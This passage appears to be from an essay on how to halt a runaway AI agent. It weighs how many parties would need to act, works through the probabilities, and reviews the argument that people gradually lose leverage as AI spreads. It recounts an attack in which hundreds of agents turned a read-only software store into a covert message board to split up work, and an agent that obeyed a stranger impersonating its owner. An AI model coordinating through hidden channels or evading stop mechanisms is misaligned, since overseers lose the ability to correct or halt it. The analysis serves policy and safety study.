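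Every company in this example was willing to act and did nothing wrong, but each could reach only part of the agent. The order of the steps also matters. Cutting the power first would stop the most activity at once, but it could destroy the record of what the agent had ordered and from whom.

The July attack followed the same pattern, since Hugging Face and Modal could act on their own machines but only OpenAI could halt the models. The attack also revealed a seventh place to intervene, the channel the agents used to communicate. They had turned a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change, into a message board. Closing it would have made it much harder for hundreds of agents to divide up the work, though it would not have stopped any single agent.

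None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey provides for halting an agent at several places at once or specifies who would be in charge.

### Any one of five, or all of three

Whether several enforcers are better than one depends on whether any of them can do the job alone. If five enforcers could each force a company to obey, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. A company would be reckless to count on none of them acting.

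Stopping an agent may require several parties to act together. If the developer, the company using the agent and its cloud provider must all act, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three act is 12.5 percent. The same problem arises when a developer rents from several cloud providers, because if only one cuts off service, the agent can keep running on the others.

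The figure of 97 percent also holds only if all five enforcers know what happened. If they all rely on a single report that arrives 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one acts is 0.3 × 0.97, or 29 percent. Recruiting five more enforcers would add less than one percentage point, because nobody acts without the report. Adding a second, independent report that also arrives 30 percent of the time would raise the chance from 29 to 49 percent, because at least one report would then arrive 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

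The real candidates share sources to a worrying degree. California relies on OpenAI's own count of its incidents, and METR relies on the records that developers give it. The useful exceptions were outsiders who had their own evidence, such as Hugging Face in 2026 and The Guardian's sources in the Israeli case. Money for one more regulator would probably be better spent on another way of finding out about incidents.

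Willingness to act can also be correlated. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own shares in AI developers, so whatever makes one of them reluctant to act is likely to affect the others. If five enforcers always made the same choice, the chance that at least one would act would fall from 97 percent to 50. Correlation helps, though, when all three parties have to act, because three that always made the same choice would all act 50 percent of the time instead of 12.5.

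A legal duty that binds all of them at once could have this effect and could also make each one more reliable. If the chance that each acts rose from 50 to 90 percent, three independent parties would all act 73 percent of the time. But if they had only the one unreliable report to act on, they would all act only 22 percent of the time.

Voluntary groups have acted together before, with difficulty. It took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses to contain the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. A participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit." These companies also had an easier choice than those enforcing oversight of an AI system would, because none of them was earning money from the worm.

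Adding enforcers also leads to more mistaken stops. If each of five parties has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly shutting down a given system, the chance that at least one will is 23 percent. Adding enforcers also gives impostors more people to impersonate. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control of its account because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

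Perez wants the law to require every party that controls one of these places to keep a working way to stop the agent there, under a plan settled before the agent goes into use. Stop orders would need authentication that the agent could neither judge nor disable. Another proposal is to build processors that shut down unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. That party could then stop them by withholding renewal, without coordinating with anyone. But a lazy official or a hostile government could also fail to renew, so somebody would still have to decide who grants the renewals and on what evidence.

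### Whether people keep their leverage

All these chances could fall as AI improves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff. Any of these people could refuse to cooperate. Once AI can do their work, a refusal does the institution much less harm, so it has less reason to respond to what people want.

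States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and their governments tend to be less accountable to those citizens.

Under this argument, people could lose control through competition alone, even if no AI system seizes power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People also cannot count on one institution to protect them from another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state while it had less need of them.

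If this is right, some enforcers would weaken much sooner than others. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and it could not replace them. A developer whose models could do the staff's work might let them go, and the safety researchers who can now embarrass a company by resigning would lose most of their influence. Strikes and boycotts would also hurt less. A cloud provider could switch off its servers even if it employed hardly anyone, so this power should last longer, though somebody at the provider would still have to want to use it.

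One objection is historical, and Borretti raises it against his own similar argument in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. Two centuries of automation have destroyed one job after another, yet rich countries still have close to full employment because people moved into new and better-paid work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. In one simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages today would therefore not prove that workers' leverage is safe, but they also wouldn't prove that it is about to vanish, because the model assumes that AI will eventually do every task.

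The link between taxes and political power is also open to doubt. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi does not think it matters much, and adds that ordinary people already have little effective say. On this view, whatever leverage they have comes from what they could do if ignored, such as voting, striking, rebelling or not turning up for work. The mechanism is different but the worry remains, because AI would remove the threat of not turning up.

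People may keep their votes longer than their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form of company for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could use that power to tax the gains from automation and share them out. For the near future this is probably the best reply, since a government that wants to be re-elected has to care about voters whether or not they work. But a vote binds a government only if the government obeys the result and the laws that follow from it, and court rulings depend on obedience in the same way.

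Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that people would fight back. He thinks the argument includes the feedback that shrinks human influence but leaves out the feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

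Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with good enough surveillance could break up a protest before it became a threat. The timing of resistance helps reconcile the two positions. Screenwriters could win limits on AI in 2023 because the studios still needed their scripts. If the studios no longer needed writers, a strike for the same limits would achieve very little.

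People could also ask their own AI systems for help. If those systems were loyal and wise, they could warn people who were losing control and suggest what to do. This advice would help more if people were losing control without noticing than if everyone noticed but each company or country was afraid to act first. Governments, for example, have had excellent advice on climate change for decades and have still done less than it called for.

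The decline might also be uneven. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, and thinks the EU's labour protections and social security could soften the shock there. A developer that wanted to sell in Europe would still face voters, workers and regulators with some power over it, even if their American counterparts had lost theirs. How much that helped would depend on how much the developer needed the European market, and whether European governments could resist copying countries that had handed more decisions to AI.
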